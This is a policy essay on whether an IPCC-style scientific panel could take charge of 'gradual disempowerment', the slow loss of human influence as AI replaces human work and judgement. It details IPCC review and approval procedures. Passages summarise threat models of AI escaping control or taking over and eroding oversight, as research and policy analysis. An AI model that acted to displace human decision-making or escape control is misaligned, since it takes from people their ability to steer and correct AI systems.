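# Scientific assessment panels as owners of slow, diffuse technological risks

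## Slow, diffuse risks and the gradual loss of human influence

A scientific assessment panel is a standing group of experts that reports to decision-makers at set intervals on what existing research shows. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which published its first report in 1990. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel for artificial intelligence. These panels cannot set limits, impose fines or shut anything down, but governments have still turned to them for problems that build up over decades from the ordinary conduct of millions of people. Climate change is the standard example.

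Gradual disempowerment may be another such problem. The term means a slow, possibly irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human work and judgement. *Human influence* here means how far outcomes in society depend on what people want and do, whereas in IPCC reports the phrase means people's effect on the climate. No regulator has the job of watching for such a loss, which raises the question of whether a panel could take charge of it.

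### Risks without an accident

A reactor accident happens at one plant on one day. The operator holds a licence, investigators can reconstruct the failure, and an inspector can order similar reactors to close. The harm from a faulty drug may surface only after thousands of patients have taken it, but the drug still has a manufacturer and a batch number, and an agency can pull it from pharmacies.

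A *slow, diffuse risk* has many small causes, a delay between cause and harm, no identifiable culprit and no triggering incident. Greenhouse gas emissions are an example. Any one flight or furnace adds too little to measure, much of the warming comes years after the emission, nobody's conduct alone explains it, and there is no single day of climate breakdown that would prompt an inquiry. The lack of a triggering incident matters a great deal because governments wrote much of their safety law after disasters.

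Risk researchers have described this idea under several names. The International Risk Governance Council held a workshop on "slow-developing catastrophic risks" in August 2011, which was the starting point for its *Governance principles for slow-developing risks that may have potentially catastrophic consequences*. *Governance of Slow-developing Catastrophic Risks* (Nursimulu, 2015) stressed that non-experts can hardly detect such a risk at first, and that it may still end in a critical shift of a whole system. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) used the term *creeping crisis*. The website of the EU's strategy for the Baltic Sea region (EUSBSR) defines a creeping crisis as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that evolves over time and space, shows first in smaller precursor events, and meets with fluctuating attention and an inadequate response.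 Applying the term therefore partly means judging how institutions responded, since a threat that authorities dealt with properly would not meet the definition.

Gradual disempowerment fits the pattern, except that experts do not agree that people are losing influence to AI or that they will. Experts broadly agree that the climate is warming and that bacteria are evolving resistance to antibiotics, and the difficulty in those cases is responding.

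### How people could lose influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argue that where economies, states and cultures have served ordinary people tolerably well, the underlying reason is that these systems could not run without people, rather than the usual explanation of votes and rights. Employers needed workers, who could strike. States needed taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, any of whom could refuse to cooperate. Culture needed people to make it and pass it on, so a way of life that ruined its own followers tended to die out with them.

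AI weakens the need for people. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to the tasks that machines could not do. A system that matches people at judgement as well as routine work leaves no obvious tasks for them to move to. Managers who keep people involved in decisions pay more for slower work and lose ground to those who remove them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes this happening through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money.

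Humans could gradually lose influence even if no AI system rebels. Researchers call the problem of getting AI systems to faithfully pursue their operators' goals *alignment*. David Duvenaud, one of the co-authors, argued in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that humanity could solve alignment and still lose control of its future.

A hypothetical insurer employs 1,000 claims handlers at €40,000 a year each, €40 million in total, and the state collects about 35 per cent of this, or €14 million, in income tax and social contributions. The insurer then replaces the handlers with an AI system that does the same work for €10 million a year. Its profit rises by €30 million, and a 25 per cent tax on profits brings in €7.5 million. If the handlers find no comparable jobs elsewhere, the state loses €6.5 million a year in revenue, in addition to any unemployment benefit it pays. It could close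 the gap by taxing the extra profit at about 47 per cent, or by taxing the supplier of the AI system, provided the supplier books its profits in the same country.

If the treasury manages this and revenue recovers, the government will depend on different people. When it was funded by taxes on wages, neglecting schools eventually left it with a poorer workforce to tax, and a general strike cut off its income. A government funded by AI profits instead needs power stations, data centres and the goodwill of a few firms. Kulveit and co-authors conclude that such a state has little incentive to keep its citizens represented. The firms, meanwhile, have more money to spend on lobbying and on influencing public opinion. If they win looser rules on automation, even more income moves from wages to profits. AI systems that produce most of what people read and watch will also affect whether people regard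 any of this as a loss.

States that depend on oil revenue are a partial precedent, and many of them are autocracies. Norway remained a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were established before it found oil. So the incentive is real, but good institutions can withstand it, at least when the people running them still have other sources of leverage.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

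Much of the writing on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity cannot recover, has pictured a single abrupt, large-scale event, typically the work of a superintelligent system, that ends or cripples civilisation. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the *decisive* hypothesis. Under the alternative *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the combined effect may be irreversible.

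Kasirzadeh illustrates the risk with an imagined 2040. Fabricated video has made rational public debate nearly impossible, hackers hijack household devices to attack power grids, surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each of these problems is already recognized, and some office deals with it. In Kasirzadeh's account, the danger comes from the way the problems worsen one another, an interaction that no office is responsible for.

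Gradual disempowerment is an accumulative risk, but the path that Kulveit and co-authors describe requires no trigger and need not end, as Kasirzadeh's does, in a collapse that everyone would notice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows for an outcome in which people remain numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost any meaningful say in where civilisation goes.

The same work gives a test for distinguishing this outcome from everyday delegation. People routinely hand decisions to pilots and pension funds, but keep ways to change the instructions or take back the authority. Disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. Even an accurate measurement of people's current influence can't show whether they could regain it later.

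### Would society correct the drift?

People might notice that they are losing influence and act to keep it. Voters could throw out a government that had stopped listening to them, customers could move their money to firms that keep humans in charge, and courts could strike down decisions for which no person answers. Davidson (2025) argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup may leave no time to react, whereas a slow drift lets people study the problem as it develops and respond, with AI's help, better than they could today. On that view, most of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait.

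*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes a sociological version of this complaint against both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit. It argues that their accounts include plenty of feedback that makes things worse but none that slows them down, and that they treat people as onlookers. Yet English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Writers Guild of America demanded protection against AI in 2023. The workers whom AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may organise better than weavers did. Jedlička also expects the European Union, with its tradition of labour protection, to absorb the shock differently from the United States or China, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of human influence less likely.

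These objections are fair, but they establish less than they seem to. Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived, and the looms stayed. The history supports the claim that people will resist, and Jedlička forecasts serious social conflict, possibly set off by the mere expectation of very powerful AI. Such a conflict would be a different outcome from gradual disempowerment, but it would not be a safe one.

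Kulveit and co-authors anticipated the objection and answered that every remedy relies on a system already under pressure. A parliament could protect human jobs, but the firms that gain from replacing people will use their growing wealth to influence parliament. Public opinion could turn against automation, but AI systems will increasingly shape it. In a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the co-authors added that even if every person had a perfectly loyal AI representative, collective action problems might remain unsolved, with each party doing what suits it and all ending up worse off.

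Which side is right depends on timing. While people still supply most of the work and taxes, they can make a government change course, so Davidson's optimism is reasonable. As that leverage shrinks, the reply from Kulveit and co-authors becomes stronger. Davidson's advice to wait also works only if somebody is watching in the meantime and can tell everyone else when to respond.

A separate dispute concerns who would lose power. Davidson expects power to concentrate in a small group of owners, executives and officials. He thinks that, if alignment is solved, the disempowerment of *all* humans is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He argues that wages may vanish, but people will own the capital, and governments can tax AI income at more than half and redistribute the revenue. Kulveit replied that ownership and redistribution both depend on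 the state's willingness to enforce them. Davidson answered that they always have. Someone writing on Kulveit's behalf then argued that wages add protection, because a worker who loses her savings can still earn, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

Kulveit also doubts that the people at the top would stay in control. Britain collects taxes in the name of a king who has almost no say in them, and AI systems that serve an institution could leave its human leaders with a similar role. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their powers quietly, since Charles I was executed. The analogy does look weak as a model of peaceful, gradual change. The disagreement matters little for most people, though, because in both outcomes the institutions they live under stop responding to their wishes.

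Slow processes may also not have time to take effect. A commenter on Kulveit's follow-up essay, *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, expects AI to advance so quickly that more chaotic upheavals come first.

### What anyone has observed so far

Nobody has yet shown gradual disempowerment at the scale of a whole society. The case for it rests on argument, and the nearest direct evidence concerns individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two were co-authors of Kulveit's. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values.

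The severe forms were rare. The most common, severe potential to distort a user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users let the assistant script their romantic messages word for word, and a few later regretted it. In a separate set of conversations on which users had left feedback, moderate or severe cases became more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, but a change in who leaves feedback could explain it. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, which suggests that customer complaints can't be relied on to correct the problem.

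None of this measures influence over an economy or a state. The study mostly records what a conversation *could* do to a user, and a chatbot can help someone misjudge a romantic relationship without changing how they vote. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) projects that human capacity to govern will decay past recovery in 15 to 20 years if nobody intervenes, but the figures come from a simulation and carry little weight as a forecast. Kulveit and co-authors propose indicators that might track the loss of influence better.

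### Why no regulator covers it

An insurance supervisor will check that the insurer in the earlier example can pay its claims and treats customers fairly. A data protection authority will ask what the AI system does with medical records, and a competition authority will ask whether the supplier dominates its market. An employment tribunal can rule on whether the redundancies followed the proper procedure. The EU's AI Act sorts systems largely by what people use them for, so the claims system will be reviewed on its own or not at all. The insurer can deservedly pass all of these checks, and its customers may get faster and more accurate decisions.

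If ten thousand firms and a few hundred public agencies do the same, each regulator will look at its own product, sector or category of harm and find nothing wrong, because nothing is wrong at that level. The loss lies in the combined effect, which no regulator has a mandate to add up. Even a regulator that did so would find it hard to act. To refuse the next firm permission, it would have to show that this firm's conduct causes harm, and the firm could truthfully answer that its own contribution is negligible.

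*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reaches a compatible view from the engineering side. Because the risk involves many AI systems and no single defining event, much of the work of managing it has to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their basic needs. This work involves tax policy, welfare, education, labour law and the rules of public administration. Ministries and parliaments hold those powers, so the authority to act exists but is divided among them. The risk has no owner in the risk manager's sense, meaning someone who holds that authority and must answer for the result.

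## What it means for a panel to own a risk

Risk managers use the word *owner* more strictly than people do in everyday speech. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defined a risk owner in its 2009 vocabulary, Guide 73, as a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage a risk". The IADC Lexicon's *Risk Owner* entry reproduces this definition for the drilling industry. ISO replaced Guide 73 in 2022 but kept the definition almost word for word, as seen in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), an identical edition of the new text.

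ISO defines a risk owner as a person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage a risk. Both are necessary, because a manager who cannot spend money or give orders will be blamed for a risk they can't control, while one who answers to nobody has little reason to make an effort. By this definition, an assessment panel cannot own the risk of gradual disempowerment, because it has no authority over the firms and ministries that adopt AI and is accountable at most for the quality of its reports.

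The UK government assigns risk owners in roughly ISO's sense. Under its *Module 1 Implementation Update*, part of its response to the Covid-19 inquiry, the energy department leads the planning for a national power cut. That suits a power cut because one ministry already deals with the electricity industry. Risks that cross departments are harder to assign an owner to, and a loss of human influence would cross nearly all of them. The National Audit Office's *Overcoming challenges to managing risks in government* (2023) asks government to be clear about who is accountable for shared risks, and cites resilience experts who found no cross-government mechanism for checking the quality of plans.

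ISO wrote its vocabulary for risks that organisations face. A company's board can assign the risk of a warehouse fire to the operations director and dismiss her if she neglects it, but no board has that authority over parliaments, firms and foreign governments. No existing body therefore meets ISO's definition of a risk owner for gradual disempowerment, so it is more useful to ask which parts of an owner's job a panel could do.

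In practice, ownership of a risk is often divided. Young, Symons and Jones (2015), in *Whose risk is it anyway?*, reviewed Australia's arrangements for bushfires, floods and other natural hazards. They asked separately who pays for a risk, who manages it and who is accountable, and found that some risks have several owners and others none. Buildings and roads had the most complete coverage. Environmental assets had much less, and no defined source of money for restoration. Ownership of a risk seems to follow ownership of property, since the owner of a road has a reason to object when it is damaged. Human influence is more like the health of a river, which matters to many people but which nobody counts as an asset.

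### Six tasks of an owner

Owning a risk involves at least six tasks. *Watching* means collecting observations regularly enough to notice a change. *Judging* means working out how large the risk is, what drives it and whether it is acceptable. *Warning* means telling the people who could act. *Recommending* means telling them what to do. *Controlling* means changing the risk itself, through a rule, a tax, a budget or a veto. *Answering for failure* means explaining the harm to somebody who can impose consequences.

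| Body | Watching | Judging | Warning | Recommending | Controlling | Answering for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics office | Yes | Little | Rarely | No | No | For wrong figures |
| IPCC | Relies on others | Size and causes | Yes | No, it describes options | No | For errors in its reports |
| Drug regulator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, to prescribers | Yes, through licences | For its licensing decisions |
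| Central bank | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes, through interest rates | For missing its inflation target |

Inflation is a diffuse risk with a real owner, the central bank. Millions of firms set prices, no single firm causes inflation, and each price increase may be sensible. Governments could still put central banks in charge of it because statisticians publish a price index every month, the bank has a numerical target, and interest rates affect the whole economy. The governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the finance minister when inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target. Gradual disempowerment has no agreed index, no target, and no single policy tool comparable to interest rates.

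Judging a risk involves two tasks, and the difference between them matters for panels. In ISO's terms, risk *analysis* establishes how big a risk is, and risk *evaluation* compares the result with criteria for what is tolerable. Suppose a panel establishes that AI systems effectively settle 60 per cent of a country's welfare claims. Whether that is too many depends on what citizens want from their welfare office, which data cannot settle. An organisation derives its criteria from its own objectives, but a society argues about its objectives, and elected politicians have a better claim than scientists to decide them. The IPCC keeps to analysis. Under its rule that reports be *policy-relevant, not policy-prescriptive*, they may describe options and their effects but may not say which to choose.

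### Assessment and its neighbours

Climate policy has separate institutions for different kinds of expert work on a risk, though people often loosely call all of it *assessment*.

Research produces new findings, as when a team drills an ice core and reconstructs the ancient atmosphere from trapped air. Monitoring repeats the same measurement over time, as the observatory on Mauna Loa in Hawaii has done for carbon dioxide since 1958. Assessment weighs what many studies show together, for people who have to make decisions. Two UN bodies founded the IPCC in 1988 to do this for the scientific literature on climate change, and its main reports appear every four to six years, according to *The Physics of Climate Variability and Climate Change* (2019). Advice goes further and recommends a course of action, as Britain's Climate Change Committee does when it proposes a limit on national emissions.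 Regulation sets binding rules, such as the EU emissions trading system's requirement that a power station surrender an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits or pay a penalty.

An assessment panel therefore depends on research and monitoring that others have already done. For gradual disempowerment, both have barely begun. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses the mathematics of group decisions to describe how power could shift from people to AI systems. The website *Tracking AI Influence* gathers indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and other social systems. The summary of Wiblin's interview with Duvenaud also mentions a "Gradual Disempowerment Index", an initiative to track how much agency people are losing.

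The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, may be the closest thing to an official assessment. It covers 26 long-term risks, and ministers plan to repeat it before the end of the current Parliament. Its chapter on AI describes several parts of the mechanism. Automation may reduce income tax receipts, a few large firms have gained market power, and fabricated content may increase mistrust of government. But the chapter presents these as separate harms and does not discuss whether together they would leave people with less say.

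### Has anyone proposed such a panel?

No one seems to have proposed a scientific panel specifically on gradual disempowerment, though several proposals come close. *Proposal for an International Panel* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) proposes one on AI safety in general. *The Intergovernmental Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, outlines a UN panel that might include a task force on AI. That panel would cover only risks of human extinction or the global collapse of civilisation, and would discuss broad social issues such as inequality only where they make a catastrophe more likely. It would probably not cover a future in which people live comfortably but have no say.

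Other authors want monitoring. Kasirzadeh calls for systems that track both individual incidents and how AI's effects accumulate and interact across society. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes an international body to watch what highly capable AI agents do in operation, and argues that monitoring suits the problem better than regulation. However, it focuses on AI that escapes human control, and gradual disempowerment can happen without such an escape.

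In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview published by the American policy research institute RAND, Benjamin Boudreaux describes plans for "agency audits" that would assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. If these audits examine only one model at a time, they could repeat the regulators' mistake of checking each part but missing the combined effect. Moon and Boudreaux also urge governments and organisations to track the human share of decision-making groups over the years, which would help, but they do not assign that work to a panel.

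The argument for a panel is therefore a reconstruction, assembled from these proposals and from the case that Kulveit and co-authors make about the risk itself. It has four premises:

1. The loss of human influence would come in small steps that no regulator sees whole.
2. A panel can establish whether it is happening.
3. Findings from a body without power change what those with power do.
4. They do so in time.

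### What would count against each premise

The first premise would be wrong if most of the loss came from a few large decisions, such as handing AI systems command of an army or the running of elections. Parliaments could then legislate on those decisions directly. Moon and Boudreaux suggest considering minimum levels of human participation in democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure, and governments don't need a panel to introduce those. The premise would also be wrong if some existing body could see the whole loss. A finance ministry comes closest because it would notice a fall in tax revenue from wages, but it would learn little from its accounts about culture or the courts.

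Whether a panel could detect the loss is much less certain. Moon and Boudreaux believe it is measurable in many kinds of decision-making, but concede that no widely accepted metrics exist. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that figures on AI use do not separate empowering from disempowering uses. Programmers who let AI write all their code, for example, may be getting more of what they want. Boudreaux suggests asking how often people override an AI's recommendations, but a falling rate could mean either that staff have stopped paying attention or that the recommendations have improved. If an AI system chooses which options people see, they may have nothing left to override.

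The assessment also depends on values, because somebody has to decide which forms of influence matter and whose interests count, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges. If two careful panels disagreed about the size of a change, that would be ordinary science. But if they agreed on every figure and still disagreed about whether people had lost influence, because their members valued different kinds of influence, the premise would be seriously in doubt.

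Findings can fail to change conduct even within a single government. The National Audit Office reports that risk assessments do not always feed into British funding decisions, even though the officials involved serve the same ministers. Competing countries have less reason to listen. In the comments on the proposed catastrophic-risk panel, one critic argued that the IPCC had not meaningfully shaped climate action, although it gained strength in a period friendly to international cooperation. The author replied that the IPCC had made the basic science hard to dispute, and that even opponents of climate policy are now careful to say they accept its key findings. That is a real achievement, but it does not show that the findings changed what people do.

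Governments may also weaken a panel's findings before publication. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) saw the appeal of an IPCC for AI risk, but noted that the IPCC's need for consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that preferred cautious estimates. They expected AI developers to press for cautious estimates too, for commercial and geopolitical reasons. Even an unweakened report that everyone believes can fail to prompt action if each country or firm would lose by acting alone. The premise would be wrong if governments with a panel behaved as they would have without one. Nobody can observe that comparison directly, so the ozone and climate records have to serve as indirect evidence.

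Timing is probably the weakest point. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small decreases in human control might escape notice until people have already ceded authority, though it suggests that long-running studies might reveal the trend sooner. Detection would not be enough if the people who received the warning could no longer act on it, and Sahoo describes how that might happen. Institutions attend to whatever provokes the most outrage, human deliberation comes to look slow and expensive, and officials delegate more to AI until they lose the skill to contest its decisions. Boudreaux adds that removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complex. A panel could publish more often than the IPCC does, perhaps every year, but it can't make legislatures respond faster.

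All four premises also have to be true. Someone who gives each a 70 per cent chance, assuming that the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument only about a 24 per cent chance. A panel costs little compared with what is at stake, though, so even a one-in-four chance of helping would easily justify it if the panel did no harm.

### The false-comfort objection

Giving a panel ownership of a risk could do harm by letting governments postpone action. A minister challenged about automated welfare decisions could reply that an independent scientific panel is responsible for the matter and will report in three years. When the report comes, the minister could welcome it and ask for further work. The panel's members would have little reason to complain, since the arrangement gives them standing and a budget. Meanwhile the public would believe that somebody was managing the risk, and campaigners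 could no longer point out that nobody was responsible for it.

*The UN's New AI Panel*, an opinion article in Fair Observer, makes a similar objection with more urgency, calling the UN's panel "a parade without a grand marshal". It proposes a global observatory, international certification and an agency to deal with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. The article is about a fast-moving danger. For a slower one, three years of study may be acceptable, which makes delay easier to defend and to repeat.

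The usual reply is that nobody can regulate a risk that nobody has described. Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023), in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, say such an observatory is necessary for more serious regulation later. The version in Noema adds that governments cannot sensibly regulate what they do not understand. Young and colleagues similarly argue that when nobody owns the risk from a natural hazard, the things it threatens become "invisible", and people may lose them without noticing.

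The reply is right that governments need some description of a problem, but it exaggerates how good the description must be. In 1858 Parliament approved the money for London's new sewers when most officials still believed that foul air spread cholera. The theory was wrong, but the sewers saved many lives. Parliament could also smell the Thames that summer, however, and gradual disempowerment may never produce anything so hard to ignore. A panel's description matters more when people cannot observe the problem themselves.

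None of this justifies calling the panel an owner. A law could require the panel to monitor the risk, assess it and warn the government, and also name the minister who must control the risk and answer for failure. A duty to respond, which requires a government to reply to an advisory body's findings but not to follow them, would make that minister's responsibility harder to overlook. If ministers resist being named, they probably wanted a panel so that they could avoid being held responsible.

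## How the IPCC produces an assessment

The IPCC performs two of a risk owner's six tasks, judging the risk and warning about it. Governments decide what a report will cover, scientists write it, and governments then agree on the wording of its summary.

Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme, founded the panel in 1988. Its 195 member governments elect a Bureau of 34 climate experts from all regions to run each round of reports. Three working groups cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change and how to adapt to them, and ways of cutting emissions. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to write for these groups, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026). Much of what outsiders know about the panel's closed meetings comes from the Bulletin's reporters, who attend them.

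The panel completed its assessment reports in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014 and 2023. The gap between them has grown from five years to nine.

### From outline to summary

The 2021 volume on physical science took almost four years from outline to publication. Experts met in May 2017 to draft the outline, which the IPCC calls *scoping*, and governments approved it that September. Governments and observer organisations then nominated authors. In early 2018, Bureau members chose among the nominees based on expertise and a mix of regions and career stages.

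The authors read the published research, write a first draft and send it to expert reviewers. A second draft goes to both experts and governments, and governments then comment on the final draft. Authors must answer every comment in writing, and separate review editors check that they do.

The volume had 234 authors from more than 60 countries and cited over 14,000 papers. The three review rounds drew 23,462, 51,387 and 3,158 comments, a total of 78,007, or about 330 per author.

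In the last step, governments approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. The summary is about 30 pages long, while the full volume runs to well over 2,000. At the approval session, the chair puts each sentence of the summary on a screen, and any delegation may object to it. Authors attend and can refuse a change that the underlying chapters do not support. When delegates cannot agree on a sentence, a smaller group tries to rewrite it separately. The full report only needs *acceptance*, which means governments agree that it gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view without going through its text.

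IPCC reports must be policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. The 2018 special report *Global Warming of 1.5°C* states that in scenarios that hold warming to about that level, carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45 per cent between 2010 and 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. It leaves governments to decide whether to aim for 1.5°C. Most of the IPCC's findings on policy have this conditional form, which allows governments that disagree about climate policy, such as those of Saudi Arabia and Denmark, to approve the same text.

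Governments can also use the rule to exclude science. In March 2026 Saudi Arabia, with India's support, demanded that a workshop's proceedings be removed from a progress report. The workshop had dealt with tipping points, levels of warming beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. Saudi Arabia complained that its organisers had bypassed the panel to give authors "prescriptive recommendations". According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a working group co-chair replied that a topic backed by so much evidence belongs in the IPCC's work. Whether ice sheets have tipping points is a scientific question, and answering it does not prescribe policy.

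### Words with numbers attached

IPCC authors cannot use "likely" as loosely as other people do. Mastrandrea and colleagues (2010), in the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors*, gave the terms fixed meanings:

| Term | Probability that the statement is true |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
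| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |

The ranges overlap, so anything very likely is also likely, and authors should pick the narrowest term they can defend. Some probabilities come from statistical analysis, and others are the agreed judgement of a group of authors.

A second scale rates *confidence* in a finding from very low to very high, without percentages. The rating depends on how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees. Authors use this scale when they have some basis for a finding but cannot put a probability on it.

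The IPCC's system of defined likelihood terms disciplines authors more than it informs readers. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave volunteers sentences from the 2007 report. The volunteers typically took "very likely" to mean well below 90 per cent, and many did so even when they could look up the official definition.

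### From "discernible" to "unequivocal"

The IPCC's best-known finding concerns human influence on the climate. Its wording changed with every report:

| Year | Judgement | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | The warming so far could be largely natural | None |
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a "discernible" human influence | None |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most of the last 50 years' warming | 66–90% on the scale then in use |
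| 2007 | Greenhouse gases very likely caused most of the warming since mid-century | Over 90% |
| 2013 | Human influence was extremely likely the dominant cause of warming since mid-century | 95–100% |
| 2021 | It is "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | None, stated as fact |

The 2021 sentence is a smaller change from the earlier reports than it appears. The 2001, 2007 and 2013 reports assessed whether people had caused *most* of the warming, while the word "unequivocal" in 2021 applies to the weaker statement that people have caused some. The stronger result comes from the 2021 report's estimate that people had warmed the planet's surface by 1.07°C since the late nineteenth century, with a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3°C. The observed warming was 1.06°C, so people had caused practically all of it.

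To reach such a figure, researchers have to separate the human contribution from everything else that moves the temperature. The usual method, which the physicist Klaus Hasselmann pioneered, treats the observed pattern of warming as a sum:

*observed warming = a × G + b × N + e*

*G* is the pattern that climate models predict from greenhouse gases, *N* is the pattern they predict from the sun and volcanoes, and *e* is the climate's own random variation, which researchers estimate by running the models with no outside influence. They look for the values of *a* and *b* that best fit the observations. Suppose *a* is between 0.7 and 1.3. The range excludes zero, so the greenhouse pattern is present in the data, and it includes 1, so the effect is about as large as the models predicted. If the range were −0.2 to 1.5 instead, greenhouse gases might have had no effect. Later studies add terms for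 other influences, such as the cooling effect of air pollution.

Several kinds of evidence narrowed that range after 1990. The warming continued, so the signal grew while the random variation stayed about the same size. Measurements also showed that the lower atmosphere was warming while the stratosphere above it cooled, which is the pattern greenhouse gases produce. A brighter sun would have warmed both layers. Around 2000, oceanographers compiled old temperature readings and found that the oceans had been gaining heat for decades.

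Satellite data had seemed to show that the lower atmosphere was barely warming, contrary to other evidence. In 2005 Carl Mears and Frank Wentz found that a widely used version of the data had the wrong correction for the satellites' slow drift, which changed the time of day at which they took readings. Fixing the error removed most of the discrepancy.

Diplomacy also influenced the 1995 wording. At the approval meeting in Madrid, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait pressed for weaker language. Delegates considered several adjectives for the human influence on climate, including "appreciable", before settling on "discernible", which the panel's chair, Bert Bolin, had suggested. The evidence available in 1995 was compatible with either word. By 2021, delegates had much less room to argue about the main finding.

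### The price of government approval

*A Model at its Limits* (Bremer and Wagner, 2025) describes the agreement of all participating governments on the state of the science as arguably a bigger achievement than the reports themselves. A minister whose officials have approved the summary word by word can hardly dismiss it later as the opinion of activists. Negotiators can treat it as common ground and argue about who should do what.

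Approving a summary commits a government to very little beyond that. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of the report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report and would agree only to "note" it.

It also gives governments a chance to remove findings that embarrass them. In Berlin in 2014, they cut graphs of emissions by country income group from the summary. Several governments feared that the grouping would count against them in the coming treaty talks. The graphs stayed in the full report, which few ministers read. Delegates were much more willing to accept findings about the world as a whole than findings about particular countries. A panel on gradual disempowerment could expect similar trouble if it compared how far each state had handed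 its administration to AI.

Because politicians and scientists settle the text together, either side can accuse the other of tampering with it. After the Madrid meeting, scientists revised one chapter of the 1995 report to take account of comments and to match the approved summary. Critics, including the physicist Frederick Seitz, accused the chapter's lead author, Ben Santer, of corrupting peer review. The IPCC's procedures had allowed the changes, but Santer faced the accusation for years.

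### Caution, and one bad mistake

In *Climate Change Prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) compared past projections with what later happened and concluded that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint and demand more evidence for an alarming claim than for a dull one. The clearest case is the IPCC's 2007 projection that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. It excluded any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow because the IPCC found no sound basis in the literature for a number. The omission was defensible and the report disclosed it, but many readers took 59 centimetres as the worst case.

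The paper is evidence that IPCC assessments tend to be cautious, not that they always are. It reviewed only a selection of topics, and it found the projections of global temperature about right. The 1990 report forecast too much warming. Its central forecast was 0.3°C per decade, but the planet has warmed at nearer 0.2°C, partly because emissions of some gases grew more slowly than the report assumed. Caution seems to do most harm where a process is poorly understood and could turn out very badly, which describes gradual disempowerment better than global temperature.

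The IPCC's most notorious error exaggerated the danger. A chapter of the 2007 volume on impacts gave a very high likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 or sooner, but so much ice could not plausibly melt that quickly. The authors had taken the date from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine interview. Reviewers questioned the passage, but the authors did not address their questions properly. The claim never reached the Summary for Policymakers. The IPCC admitted the mistake in January 2010, after critics had made it a scandal.

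The UN and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of the world's science academies, to examine the panel's procedures. Its review, *Climate Change Assessments* (2010), found that the process had worked well overall but needed tighter management. It recommended an executive committee, a conflict-of-interest policy, stronger review editors and clearer marking of sources that had not been peer reviewed. It also criticised IPCC authors for attaching high confidence to statements too vague to be wrong. The IPCC adopted most of the recommendations. Its own reviewers had spotted the original problem and it still got through, so a large number of review comments is not enough to prevent errors.

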